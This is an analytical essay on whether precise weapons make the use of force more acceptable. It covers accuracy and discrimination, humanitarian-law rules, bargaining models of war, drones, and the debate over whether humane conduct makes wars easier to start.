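# Weapon Precision and the Acceptability of Using Force

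## What precision and acceptability mean

A precise weapon strikes close to its intended target and does limited damage around it. Armed forces want such weapons because they are militarily useful. Markham and Schmitt (2013) observe in *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict* that armed forces also want them because the international community increasingly expects attackers to avoid harming civilians. Precision may also lead a government to use force more often, or for lesser causes, because a weapon that kills fewer bystanders removes one reason for holding back, though this effect is disputed.

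Claiming that a weapon will spare civilians does not always make people accept it. The neutron bomb, officially an enhanced-radiation weapon, is a small thermonuclear weapon that kills by neutrons and produces less blast than other nuclear weapons. Its defenders in the late 1970s said that it would spare civilians, but it was widely condemned. Defenders of guided munitions, which are bombs, shells and missiles that correct their course towards a target after release, said much the same, and these weapons became normal equipment. The two weapons may have really differed in how far they would have spared civilians, or people may have been judging something other than civilian harm. The puzzle is hard to state without first distinguishing the several meanings of "precise" and "acceptable".

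### Accuracy, precision and discrimination

Accuracy is how close a weapon lands to its aim point. The usual measure is circular error probable, the radius of a circle within which half of the weapons fall. Schmitt (2005), in *Precision attack and international humanitarian law*, gives a radius of about 3,300 feet for bombs from an American B-17 in the Second World War. For the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), an ordinary bomb with a satellite-guided tail kit, the radius is about 20 feet, even from 15 miles away. Half of JDAMs still land outside that circle, and the measure doesn't show how far outside.

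In American military doctrine, as Schmitt reports it, precision includes finding and identifying a target, hitting it accurately and in time, and checking whether to strike again. In everyday speech, people use the word more loosely to mean accurate delivery with limited effects, and they tend to leave out identifying the target. So a strike can be precise in the everyday sense and still hit people who had no part in the war.

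On 28 February 2026, missiles hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. NPR's reporting, in Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), said at least 165 civilians died, many of them children, and described a preliminary American assessment that the United States was at fault. Video of the strike suggested that the missiles were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which are accurate. The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. A wall built sometime between 2013 and 2016 separated it from the base, but outdated American target lists may still have shown the building as military. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, gave a toll of at least 175 and attributed the strike to a "targeting error". The full findings were still unpublished in October 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of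 Iranian Kids* (2026). If the early account is right, the missiles hit the location planners had chosen, and better guidance would not have prevented the deaths.

Weapons have long landed where they were aimed and still hit the wrong target. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, John Hamre (1999), then deputy secretary of defence, testified that "we had the target located in the wrong building". According to prepared testimony on the CIA's website, the mistake came from databases that still listed the embassy at its earlier address. Markham and Schmitt recount that American aircraft in Afghanistan twice struck warehouses of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and the weapons again fell exactly where the crews had aimed them.

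Discrimination matters most to civilians. It is the degree to which a weapon, as actually used, harms intended military targets and spares civilians. Accuracy improves discrimination, partly because a weapon that lands closer to its target needs a smaller charge to destroy it. The size of the blast, the time of day and the choice of target also matter. A very large bomb that hits a command post in the cellar of an apartment block is accurate but discriminates badly. In the opening puzzle, the claims for the neutron bomb were based on reduced blast, while those for the guided weapon were based on better delivery.

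### Distinction, proportionality and the decision to fight

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of armed conflict, protects civilians through rules that include distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at military targets. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. When a person's status is in doubt, attackers must treat that person as a civilian. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage the attacker expects. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out both rules. The United States and Israel have not joined it, though Markham and Schmitt note that both countries accept its core targeting rules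 as generally reflecting customary law.

Proportionality depends on what a commander could reasonably expect before a strike, so the number of dead does not by itself determine whether the strike was lawful. It also depends on how the expected civilian harm compares with the expected military gain. Schmitt stresses that the test is whether the harm is "excessive", not whether it is "extensive". A strike that kills many civilians may be lawful if the expected gain is large enough, while one that kills few may be unlawful if the gain is trivial. Sari, in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule*, describes the rule as an absolute ceiling on expected incidental harm, which is consistent with Schmitt's reading if the ceiling rises with the military gain.

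A strike can therefore break the rule even if it is highly precise, or satisfy it even if it is imprecise. Some weapons are illegal however precise they are. Markham and Schmitt's list includes poison, chemical and biological weapons, and lasers designed to blind, which are forbidden even when an attacker could use them on a lawful target without risk to civilians. Sparing bystanders has never been the law's only purpose, and a public that is repelled by a weapon that can spare civilians is not necessarily confused.

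Better weapons also change the standard by which people judge attackers. Schmitt thinks a bomber as inaccurate as the B-17 would count as an indiscriminate weapon today, because crews could not reliably aim it at a military objective. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces used computer models to predict civilian casualties, and a strike needed the defence secretary's approval if the estimate exceeded 30. No law required this, and Schmitt's explanation is that the United States knew it would be judged more harshly for civilian deaths because of its capabilities. Precision may therefore make it easier to decide on a strike, but also harder to excuse one that goes wrong.

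Distinction and proportionality in attack both concern how to fight. Just war theory, the philosophical tradition on the ethics of war, calls this the question of conduct, or *jus in bello*, and separates it from the question of resort, or *jus ad bellum*, which is whether to fight at all. A government can take scrupulous care to spare civilians in an aggressive war or fight brutally in self-defense. Precision is a matter of conduct, but the worry is that it also affects resort by lowering the threshold for using force, meaning how strong the reasons must be before a government decides to attack. The threshold matters for single strikes as well as whole wars, since a government already at war decides every day which targets are worth hitting.

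### Four senses of "acceptable"

A use of force may be acceptable because it is morally justified, it is lawful, the public approves of it, or, in a minimal sense, leaders are willing to choose it. In practice, some uses of force are acceptable in one of these senses but not in others.

On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. The Air Force's inspector general found no violation of law and no negligence, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*, and called the strike "an honest mistake". Video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, but nobody noticed at the time. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC, 2021) responded by calling for long-overdue changes to American policy on lethal force. Both positions can be correct, because the inspector general was asking whether anyone had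 broken the law, while CIVIC was asking whether the United States should keep targeting people this way.

Moral justification requires more than legality or precision. *Towards a genealogy of precision in discourse on drone warfare* (Curran, 2019) surveys several writers on this point. The political theorist Maja Zehfuss objects that praise for precision reduces ethics to killing only the intended people, which leaves open who may be targeted. Michael Walzer, a leading just war theorist, accepts that drones can attack precisely but gives them moral credit only when the targets are a critical threat and the state knows a good deal about them.

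Public approval and leaders' choices are matters of fact, and they influence each other. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) begin by observing that leaders who decide on force must win both the war and support at home. Approval therefore makes a strike politically easier, but a leader may still hold back from a popular strike for fear of retaliation, or order an unpopular one in secret. Approval also does not make a strike right, since majorities can back an unjust strike or reject a just one.

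In the opening puzzle, the spread of guided bombs shows what governments chose and what their publics tolerated, but it is weak evidence that any particular use was justified. Similarly, the outcry over the neutron bomb does not prove that its critics had the better argument.

### What comes along with precision

Suppose a government acquires precise weapons and then attacks more often. Precision is only one possible cause, because it rarely arrives alone.

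Walsh and Schulzke separate two properties that people tend to merge when debating drones. Selectivity is the ability to identify and strike a well-defined target, such as one vehicle or one person, while minimising harm to nearby civilians. It is close to what discrimination means here. Pilot invulnerability is the ability to fight while keeping one's own personnel out of danger, and it grows with the operator's distance from the enemy. Operator safety is a more general name for it, since the person at risk need not be a pilot.

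For most of the history of modern weapons, armed forces had to trade selectivity against the safety of their own troops. Mortars are typically more selective than field artillery, but their crews work closer to the enemy. Walsh and Schulzke write that strike aircraft lose selectivity when they climb to avoid anti-aircraft fire. Schmitt adds that guided weapons often become more accurate when crews release them from higher up, because they have longer to home in. Both claims can be true if height improves the weapon's aim but worsens the crew's view of the target, which is one more reason to distinguish accuracy from discrimination.

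Armed drones sharply narrowed the trade-off. They can circle for long periods, which gives operators time to identify a target and wait until bystanders have moved away. Their pilots may sit thousands of miles away. Walsh and Schulzke point out that enemies could shoot down the entire American drone force without killing anyone. When a state strikes more readily after acquiring drones, the cause could therefore be the safety of bystanders or of pilots.

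The difference between operator safety and precision matters morally as well as statistically. Operator safety removes the military casualties that erode support for a war at home, and it encourages moral hazard, which means taking more risks because someone else bears the harm. Precision reduces that harm. A leader who strikes more often because pilots are safe may be shifting the danger of war onto foreigners, while one who does so because bystanders are safer may be responding to a real fall in the harm from each strike.

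Cost, speed and surveillance complicate matters further. Schmitt put the price of a JDAM at roughly $20,000 and noted that most aircraft could readily carry it, so its low price alone might explain much of its use. Accurate weapons also need fewer missions per target, which frees aircraft for other targets and speeds up a campaign. Speed can make discrimination harder, because planners have less chance to assess a target that will soon be gone. Better surveillance generally helps discrimination, and Schmitt treats surveillance as part of precision.

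To isolate the effect of precision, a researcher needs cases that differ only in precision. A guided and an unguided bomb dropped from the same aircraft at the same height would come close, but there are few such pairs in history. Researchers can construct them in a survey experiment, where respondents are randomly given different versions of a scenario, so differences in their answers must come from the wording. Walsh and Schulzke's book is based on a series of these experiments.

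### Compared with what?

Calling a weapon humane means comparing it, often implicitly, with what the attacker would have done without it. Civilians near a target are very probably better off if a guided bomb replaces an unguided one, but even a small guided bomb makes them worse off if the attacker would otherwise have left the target alone.

Schmitt writes that precision lowers harm per use, the expected civilian harm from one strike, because attackers hit the right target more often, use smaller charges and need fewer repeat strikes. He also observes that precision allows attacks on targets that were previously off limits because the likely civilian harm would have been excessive, especially in cities and at sites with both civilian and military functions. These attacks usually cause some civilian harm, so the potential harm to the population rises. But he expects attackers who aim for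 particular effects to need fewer targets, and the war to end sooner.

Total civilian deaths depend on the number of strikes as well as the deaths per strike. If a new weapon cuts expected civilian deaths from ten per strike to two, total deaths will fall if the attacker carries out the same number of strikes, stay the same if it carries out five times as many, and rise if it carries out more than that. Which of these happens cannot be predicted from measurements of the weapon alone.

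People who agree on all the facts about a weapon can still disagree about whether its use is acceptable because they compare it with different alternatives. The philosopher Tamar Meisels, whom Curran quotes, calls the surgical killing of identified enemy combatants "as good as war gets", comparing it with battles that kill young conscripts and cause large-scale collateral damage. A critic who believes the government would otherwise have done nothing, or sent police, compares the same strike with an alternative in which few or no people die.

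### Drones, recommending systems and autonomous weapons

Public debate often confuses remotely piloted drones, AI decision-support systems and autonomous weapons, which differ in who or what selects the target. With a remotely piloted drone, a person at a distance selects the target and releases the weapon. An AI decision-support system processes large amounts of data to assist military decisions, for instance by recommending targets. A person still decides whether to attack, but may do so in haste, relying on the recommendation. The ICRC lists decision-support systems separately from autonomous weapons and warns that they can be unreliable and unpredictable.

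An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. This is, in substance, the definition that the ICRC (2026) says it shares with many states. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, the weapon does this by matching sensor readings to a generalised "target profile". The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or exactly when and where force will be applied.

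Greater autonomy is thus different from greater accuracy. A guided bomb can be extremely accurate without selecting its own target, and an autonomous weapon can land exactly on an object that its software has misclassified. The failure at Minab was probably in a list that people had drawn up before the launch and could have corrected. An autonomous weapon does part of the target identification after activation, and how well it discriminates depends on how closely the target profile fits the people and objects that its sensors detect.

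## Formal models of precision and the decision to fight

### The break-even point

Total harm equals the number of uses multiplied by the harm per use. When harm per use falls by a fraction *r*, total harm rises only if the number of uses grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − *r*). If deaths per strike drop from ten to two, a fall of 80%, this break-even factor is five. It is two for a fall of 50% and twenty for a fall of 95%.

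David Friedman's *Drones, The Geneva Convention, and Other Ambiguous Goods* extends this trade-off beyond drones to the Geneva Conventions and the old practice of parole, under which a captured soldier could go home if he promised not to fight until exchanged. Each reduces the damage a war does, and so encourages more war. Friedman thinks that theory alone cannot settle which effect is larger. The answer depends on what he calls the "elasticity of supply of war", meaning how strongly the amount of war responds to the harm it does. For small changes, total harm grows if this elasticity is greater than one, so that a 1% fall in harm per use of force brings more than a 1% rise in uses.

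The formula uses average harm per strike, but the extra strikes may not be average. Suppose an attacker used to carry out 100 strikes, each killing ten civilians, for a total of 1,000 deaths. With the new weapon, the same 100 strikes kill 200. The attacker then also strikes urban targets it used to avoid, killing four civilians each time. After 200 of these extra strikes, the total is back at 1,000, although the number of strikes has only tripled. Schmitt's observation that precision opens up urban targets is therefore a reason to expect the break-even point to come early.

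Civilian deaths are also only part of the harm. A weapon that spares every bystander may still draw a government into a war that kills thousands of soldiers. If fighting is easy to sustain, a war may drag on, and people may live under the threat of attack for years. The weapon can also prevent wars by frightening someone into backing down. Nobody can directly count the wars avoided this way, and they could outweigh everything else.

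### Why cheaper war need not mean more war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, shows why governments don't necessarily fight more when war becomes less destructive. He starts from the premise that war destroys things both sides value, so they could both do better by agreeing in advance to the outcome they expect from the war and skipping the fighting. What needs explaining is why they sometimes fail to agree.

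In Fearon's model, states A and B dispute something they can divide, such as territory, with a total value of 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and otherwise B does. Fighting costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*, both measured against the value of the prize. War is therefore worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. Both prefer a settlement to war if A's share is more than *p* − *a* and less than *p* + *b*. The width of this bargaining range is *a* + *b*, the combined cost of fighting.

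Fearon illustrates this with two sides bargaining over $100. Each has an even chance of winning it all in a war, and fighting costs each side $20, so war is worth $30 to each. Both sides do better than war under any division that gives each at least $31. If new weapons cut the cost of fighting to $5 each, war is worth $45 to each, and this bargaining range shrinks to divisions that give each side at least $45. Walsh and Schulzke use this logic to explain the worry about drones, which narrow the bargaining range, whereas nuclear weapons widened it by greatly raising the cost of war.

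Even a narrow bargaining range, however, contains a deal that both sides would accept. If A knows B's costs of war, it can demand a share of *p* + *b*, the most B will concede. Lowering A's costs then leaves the deal unchanged, and lowering B's costs gets B better terms, but neither change causes a war.

Because Fearon measures costs against the stakes, halving the cost of fighting has the same effect in his model as doubling the value of whatever is in dispute. States may therefore become willing to fight over a quarrel that was once too minor. But war still occurs only if something prevents a settlement. Fearon finds two explanations convincing: states have private information and reason to lie about it, or they can't trust each other to keep a bargain.

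### An example with hidden costs

Suppose A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand for a share *x* of the prize. A knows its own cost of fighting, *a*, but knows only that B's cost, *b*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum *M*, which is greater than *a*.

B gets 1 − *x* if it accepts and 1 − *p* − *b* if it fights, so it fights when *b* is less than *d* = *x* − *p*, the amount by which A's demand exceeds its chance of winning. Since *b* is spread evenly between 0 and *M*, the chance of war is *d*/*M*.

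A must now choose *d*. If B accepts, A gets *p* + *d*, and if B fights, A gets *p* − *a*. Weighting these by their probabilities gives A an expected payoff of

*p* + *d*(*M* − *a* − *d*)/*M*.

This is highest when *d* = (*M* − *a*)/2. Dividing by *M* gives the chance of war under A's best demand:

(1 − *a*/*M*)/2.

A deliberately accepts some risk of war because a tougher demand gets it more if B turns out to have high costs. The lower A's own cost of war, *a*, the more risk it accepts. If *a* were at least *M*, A would demand only *p* and there would be no war.

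The table below shows three cases. The last two columns give each side's expected cost of war as a share of the prize, calculated as the chance of war times the side's average cost if war happens. B fights only if its costs are below *d*, so its average cost in a war is *d*/2.

| Case | *a* | *M* | Chance of war | A's expected cost | B's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old weapons | 0.2 | 0.4 | 25% | 0.050 | 0.013 |
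| War becomes cheaper for A only | 0.1 | 0.4 | 37.5% | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| War becomes cheaper for both | 0.1 | 0.2 | 25% | 0.025 | 0.006 |

When the weapon lowers only A's cost of fighting, A's expected cost falls by a quarter and B's more than doubles. Their combined cost rises slightly, so in this case the extra wars more than cancel the saving. When the weapon also spares B's people and *M* halves, the chance of war returns to 25% and the combined cost is half what it was at the start. B is now less likely to accept a harsh demand, and A, knowing this, asks for less.

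The chance of war depends on the ratio of *a* to *M*, so lowering only the attacker's costs makes war more likely. Operator safety does this almost by definition. Precision is harder to classify. It lowers B's costs by sparing B's civilians, but it may also lower A's. Walsh and Schulzke note that civilian deaths make people at home and abroad less willing to support a war.

B could try to avoid war by telling A what its costs are, but A would have little reason to believe it. Whatever its real costs, B wants to seem willing to fight because A would then make it a better offer. Fearon shows that in this model mere announcements generally leave both A's demand and the risk of war unchanged. His example is July 1914, when Russia warned that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings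 had little effect in Berlin.

### When sparing the other side makes war more likely

In the third case, the fall in *M* lowers B's average cost of war and leaves A less uncertain about B's costs. The reduced uncertainty brings the risk back down. If a weapon instead reduces a cost that everyone already knew B would bear, the risk rises.

*How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War* (Polachek and Xiang, 2008) illustrates this with numbers, although its subject is trade. In its example, the prize is $100, the odds are even, A's cost is $20, and B's is anywhere from $0 to $40. This is the first row of the table in dollars, and the chance of war is again 25%. If war would also cost each side $10 in lost trade, and both know this, the chance of war falls to zero. Known costs reduce the risk no matter who bears them, because a settlement saves more and A has more to lose by demanding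 too much.

In the reverse example, a new weapon removes a known cost of $10 from each side, and the chance of war rises from zero to 25% even though the savings are equal. If only B had a known cost of $10, removing it would raise the chance of war from 12.5% to 25%. So sparing B's civilians could make war either less or more likely, depending on whether A could already predict how much B would suffer. Which case better describes a real precise weapon is an empirical question outside these models.

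Surprise attack gives another reason to doubt that savings for B are harmless. Suppose A would win 60% of the time if it struck first but only 40% if B did, and war would cost them *a* and *b* respectively. A will keep to a peace deal only if its share is at least 0.6 − *a*, and B only if A's share is no more than 0.4 + *b*. A deal can therefore hold only if the combined cost of war is at least 0.2, so a saving for B threatens peace as much as an equal saving for A. If precise weapons cut the combined cost from 0.3 to 0.15, no deal is stable, although both sides would still prefer peace to war.

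Fearon doubts that leaders are often in this extreme position. He writes that even in 1914 they did not think the advantage of striking first made war inevitable. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages worsen other problems by narrowing the bargaining range. In *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, Sterbenz and Trager (2019) warn that autonomous weapons could make first strikes more attractive because the weapons can act faster than people and might disable an opponent's forces. They also suggest that such weapons might reduce the risk of war by removing some human error and panic.

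A weapon may also change the odds of winning. In the worked example, these odds (*p*) do not affect the chance of war, because when A is stronger, it demands more and B concedes more. In *A Theory of the Laws of War*, Posner (2002) instead assumes that nations become more inclined to fight as their weapons become more effective, and less inclined as weapons become more destructive. A precise weapon is often both more effective and less destructive, so on these assumptions it encourages conflict in two ways. Posner concludes that nations would, in theory, want laws that permit destructive weapons but limit their effectiveness, which would favor roughly the opposite of a precise weapon.

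### Moral hazard and the lesson of safer cars

So far A has been a single decision-maker that bears its own costs. Real leaders often don't, which creates moral hazard. A leader who orders a strike may gain politically while foreign civilians are harmed. Fearon thinks it matters greatly in practice that leaders can enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the costs, but he leaves this out of his model.

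Moral hazard arises when the burdens of using force shrink faster for the leader than for everyone else, as with a drone that removes all risk to pilots but still kills some bystanders. Striking more often because bystanders really are safer is not necessarily moral hazard.

A related idea, the Peltzman effect, is that people take more risks when they are better protected. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safety devices required by American law had not reduced road deaths, because better-protected drivers drove more dangerously. Some of his data suggested that fewer car occupants but more pedestrians were dying. But in 2003 the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat-belt use reduced total road deaths in the United States, and they found no significant support for the idea that it encouraged careless driving. So even if protection leads people to take more risks,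 the added risk need not cancel the benefit.

This evidence is of limited use in thinking about war. A seat belt protects the driver, who decides how fast to go, so its military counterpart is operator safety. Precision is more like a car designed to do less damage to pedestrians, which gives drivers less selfish reason to speed up than a seat belt does. Drivers also don't set out to hit anyone and would usually make the trip anyway, whereas a government may be choosing whether to attack at all. A reckless driver risks injury, prosecution and higher insurance premiums, while the relatives of someone killed in a foreign strike usually can't vote against the leader who ordered it. Because of this last difference, moral hazard may be worse in war than on the road.

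Lin-Greenberg (2018) argues in *Wargame of Drones* that states use force more often when drones replace crewed aircraft, but that drones also help to limit escalation. He told MIT News, in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, that a state whose drone is shot down loses only a machine, so it has less cause to retaliate. In 1960, for example, the Soviet Union shot down and captured the American pilot Gary Powers, which led to the cancellation of a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev. Lin-Greenberg thinks the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone.

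If he is right, the break-even calculation has to include the chance that each use of force escalates. More frequent clashes could then do less total harm. But he also warns of moral hazard, and says the pattern so far may not continue, since leaders may start to send drones against targets that provoke a major response. His argument depends on the absence of a pilot, so it would apply equally to an inaccurate drone.

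### Cheap threats

Force that a state can use with little loss or expense might also prevent fighting altogether. If everyone knows that the state can carry out a threat this way, its opponent may give in before the first strike.

This reverses an older view of threats, which the strategist Thomas Schelling did much to develop. Anyone can bluff, so a state has to show it is serious by accepting a sacrifice or risk that a bluffer would avoid. An army might burn the bridge behind it. During the Cold War, the United States stationed troops in Germany who could not have stopped a Soviet invasion, but whose deaths would have drawn their country into the war.

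In *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, Zegart (2014) argues that drones may reverse this logic. Sending ground troops shows that a government is willing to start a war, but the opponent may reasonably expect its public to tire of the casualties. Drones put no pilots at risk and cost less than crewed aircraft (she gives about $12 million for an MQ-9 Reaper and about ten times that for an F-22 fighter). A government can therefore credibly threaten to keep fighting, and the opponent can't hope to outlast it. Stanford reported that in later research, Zegart found the best opportunities for such threats where a state with armed drones confronts opponents that have none.

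Sterbenz and Trager largely agree about weak opponents. They write about autonomous weapons, but much of their evidence comes from remotely piloted drones, and their argument depends on the low cost of using force. A threat is credible if the value of the prize multiplied by the chance of winning exceeds the cost of fighting. Suppose A values a border post at 10 and has an even chance of taking it. If fighting costs 6, A would lose 1 on average by carrying out its threat, so B can ignore the threat. If fighting costs 2, A would gain 3 on average, and B should take the threat seriously.

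When fighting cost 6, A had little reason to raise the matter of the border post. Because these weapons lower that cost, Sterbenz and Trager expect states that have them to issue more threats over minor issues. Each threat may be more likely to succeed without violence, but there will be more of them, and some will fail. They also expect strong states to rely more on their reputation for following through, which can lead both sides to fight over something trivial because neither wants to be seen backing down.

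Cheap weapons make much less difference against an opponent that can hit back hard. Sterbenz and Trager point out that most of a state's losses in such a war come from what the enemy does. Moving a few drones to the border of a nuclear power is very weak evidence that a state is willing to endure a nuclear war. States would still need tripwire troops, and risking soldiers' lives might become an even stronger signal once it was no longer militarily necessary.

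A threat also has to come with a believable promise to stop if the other side complies. Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto argue in the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021) that drones are poor at conveying this promise. They accept that constant surveillance and low-risk strikes can impose heavy costs on terrorist groups, but they find that the same features make threats less clear and assurances of restraint less convincing. A militant who expects the strikes to continue whatever he does has no reason to give in. This seems to me the most serious objection to Zegart, because the ease of continuing the strikes makes the threat credible but also undermines the promise to stop.

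When a threat works, B gives up something it would otherwise have kept, and a count of the dead doesn't include that loss. The loss may be welcome if B was planning a massacre, and much less so if A wanted B's territory.

### What models can and cannot settle

Models are most useful for catching mistakes in arguments that sound right. Erik Gartzke, Quan Li and Charles Boehmer argued in 2001 that the prospect of losing trade could not deter war, because state A would demand more from state B if B had more to lose. Polachek and Xiang checked the algebra and found that the demand in the 2001 example was not A's best one. When A made its best demand instead, the chance of war fell. The claim that cheaper weapons must cause more wars fails similarly, because with full information such weapons change only the terms of peace.

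Nobody has measured *a* and *M* for a real dispute, and the 25% and 37.5% in the table are not empirical estimates. Even good measurements might not make particular wars predictable. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that if war results from uncertainty, explaining why one crisis led to war and another did not is rather like explaining why a coin came up heads.

The results also depend on what the modeller counts as a cost. In Fearon's model, peace has no cost, but Coe argues in *Economic Origins of War and Peace* that peace is sometimes more costly than war, and that some wars therefore leave people better off overall. On that view, a weapon that makes war more likely is not necessarily bad. Assessing the effects of precision in practice requires knowing whose costs it reduces, whether the other side can see the reduction, and how much more often governments then attack.

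## The moral arguments: humane conduct against easier wars

Even an exact count of the extra strikes that precise weapons bring about would not show whether those strikes were wrong. Some critics make what could be called the easier-wars argument. They say that precision lowers the political and moral barriers to using force, and that governments use more force when those barriers fall. They also hold that most of the added force is unjustified and does more wrong than the sparing of bystanders does good. David Cortright, a professor of peace studies, applied this argument to drones in Cato Unbound's *License to Kill*. His opponents and others have since found reasons to doubt every step.

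### Tolstoy's worry

The argument is much older than guided weapons. The First Geneva Convention of 1864 set rules for the treatment of sick and wounded soldiers. The founders of the Red Cross worked for such rules and assumed that wars would continue. According to Whitney's *No Such Thing as Humane War* (2021), Leo Tolstoy thought such reform dangerous because he believed that nations would fight less if war stayed agonizing, and that humane wars would be easier to start and more likely to drag on.

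Samuel Moyn, a historian and law professor at Yale, argues in his book *Humane* (2021) that American wars since 2001 have proved Tolstoy right. Drones, special forces and government lawyers made the fighting less brutal, and the wars became endless. His main example is Barack Obama. In his Guardian article *How the U.S. Created a World of Endless War* (2021), Moyn writes that Obama greatly expanded the war on terror while "making it sustainable for a domestic audience".

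Tolstoy came to think that campaigning for humane war made no more sense than campaigning for humane slavery, as Keenan (2022) notes in *The fight for humane war*, a review of Moyn's book. The comparison works only if war, like slavery, is always wrong. Someone who thinks that a few wars are just has a reason to make those wars less cruel. Moyn is not a pacifist. He says in The Nation's *The Problem With Making War "Humane"* that people should keep trying to reduce suffering in war but never separate that effort from the effort to prevent and end wars.

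### Does precision make force cheaper?

Dead soldiers, lost votes, angry allies or a bad conscience can all make a leader hesitate to use force. In 2012, the philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps worried about conscience. Foreign Policy In Focus' *As Drones Grown More Precise, Their Targets Become Increasingly Vague* quotes their warning that accurate drones may let policymakers become lax about who should be a target. Kaag and Kreps contrast the exactness of the weapon with the vagueness of terms such as "enemy combatant" and "contingent threat".

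Walzer (2016) thinks something like this happened in the United States. His *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare* gives drones a qualified defense but calls them a "dangerously tempting technology". He cites a New York Times report that the Obama administration counted every military-age man in a strike zone as a combatant. Suppose a strike would kill one insurgent leader and six unknown men near him. The expected harm may well be excessive if the six count as civilians, but counting them as combatants reduces the expected civilian harm to zero and allows the strike, although nobody has learned anything about them.

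Walzer also reports that American officials tried to add drug dealers in Afghanistan to the target list because the Taliban profited from the trade, and that NATO allies apparently blocked the attempt. He attributes these episodes to the general ease of drone strikes, including the safety of the operators, so they are weak evidence about the effect of precision alone.

A Hoover Institution commentary on new military technology links precision more closely to looser rules, and approves of the link. It argues that modern weapons are more focused than those people had in mind when they devised older ideas of harm, so Western states should reconsider whether civilian infrastructure ought to be immune from attack. They might, for example, paralyze Iran's banks or stock market instead of launching attacks that could kill thousands. That could well kill fewer people, but it would also widen the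 range of targets in just the way Kaag and Kreps feared.

Precision can also make force less acceptable, since attackers with better weapons face the harsher judgment that Schmitt described. Mégret (2013), in *The Humanitarian Problem with Drones*, describes a "paradox of precision" in which people are more indignant about civilian deaths from a guided missile than about the same number from an ordinary bomb. A drone operator also can't claim to have fired in haste to save his own life. Whether precision makes force more acceptable overall depends on how often strikes go wrong and whether anyone finds out, so governments have a motive for secrecy.

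Moyn compares two historical cases to argue that humane conduct made war politically easier. In 1969 Americans learned that their soldiers had massacred hundreds of South Vietnamese civilians at My Lai, and the news strengthened a large antiwar movement. In 2004 they saw photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, but on Moyn's account the response ended the abuse without ending the war.

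Keenan doubts that concern for humane conduct explains the difference. He points out that the Iraq war drew enormous protests and that Americans had other reasons to react differently. About 2.7 million Americans served in Vietnam, many as conscripts, and 58,000 died. Some 7,000 died in Afghanistan and Iraq combined, and those wars followed an attack on the United States. Keenan agrees with Moyn that war has become more humane and may become endless, but he thinks that precise technology and the wish to protect American troops helped produce both trends. If so, the public may have tolerated the later wars mainly because so few Americans were dying in them.

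### Does cheaper force mean more force?

In the bargaining model, reducing the burden of war need not lead to more war, because the two sides can still settle. Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of international politics, had a simpler reason to doubt that weapons lead to war. Cortright quotes his remark about nuclear weapons that people "have arms because they deem it necessary to fight", rather than fighting because they have arms. Cortright replies that weapons affect how great a burden leaders expect an intervention to be and whether they think it can succeed.

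His best evidence is a 2011 British Ministry of Defence study, which described the use of force in Pakistan and Yemen as "totally a function of the existence of an unmanned capability". Crewed aircraft and commando raids were possible, but decision-makers thought them too risky. This supports the claim that making force easier to use leads to more of it, but force was easier to use there because the drones carried no crew, and the passage doesn't depend on how accurately they fired.

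In Brookings' *Drones Are a Challenge — and an Opportunity*, Benjamin Wittes and Ritika Singh reply to Cortright that the alternative to targeted killing is usually killing that is less targeted, and seldom an arrest. They think the United States was never going to leave militants in Pakistan and Yemen alone, so without drones it might have used far more violence. Cortright disagrees in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Wittes and Singh*. He accepts that drones distinguish better between civilians and combatants, but he argues that without them American leaders would have had to deal with terrorism by nonmilitary means, because bombing along the Afghan border would have been indiscriminate and raids there too dangerous.

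They may each be right about different targets. In May 2011 American commandos flew deep into Pakistan to kill Osama bin Laden, so the United States would accept serious risks to kill an important enough man. It seems much less likely to have sent commandos after the low-level fighters who, according to Cortright, made up most of the dead in the drone campaign. Drones probably replaced other kinds of force against a few leaders and added to the force used against everyone else.

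Wittes and Singh don't really deny that lower risk to troops can lead to more use of force, so the disagreement is over whether the added force is a bad thing. They doubt that the 2011 NATO intervention in Libya would have been politically possible if American forces had been in serious danger, and they think it probably saved many lives. The Obama administration also argued that the campaign fell outside the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law that limits a president's power to fight without the approval of Congress, partly because American troops faced so little danger.

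### Is the added force unjustified?

Cortright thinks it mostly is, for two reasons. He reads just war doctrine as starting from a presumption against force, and thinks an honest application of it would rule out most of the wars that political leaders call just. He also thinks force rarely works against terrorism, citing a 2008 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, of how 268 terrorist groups ended. About 43% joined the political process, effective policing ended 40%, and military force ended only 7%.

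These figures are weaker evidence against military force than they appear. Governments tend to send armies against the groups that police can't reach, so armies may have faced the hardest cases. A strike can also prevent an attack without ending the group that planned it. The figures are still evidence against expecting drones to win the war on terror, an expectation that Cortright and Walzer both call an illusion.

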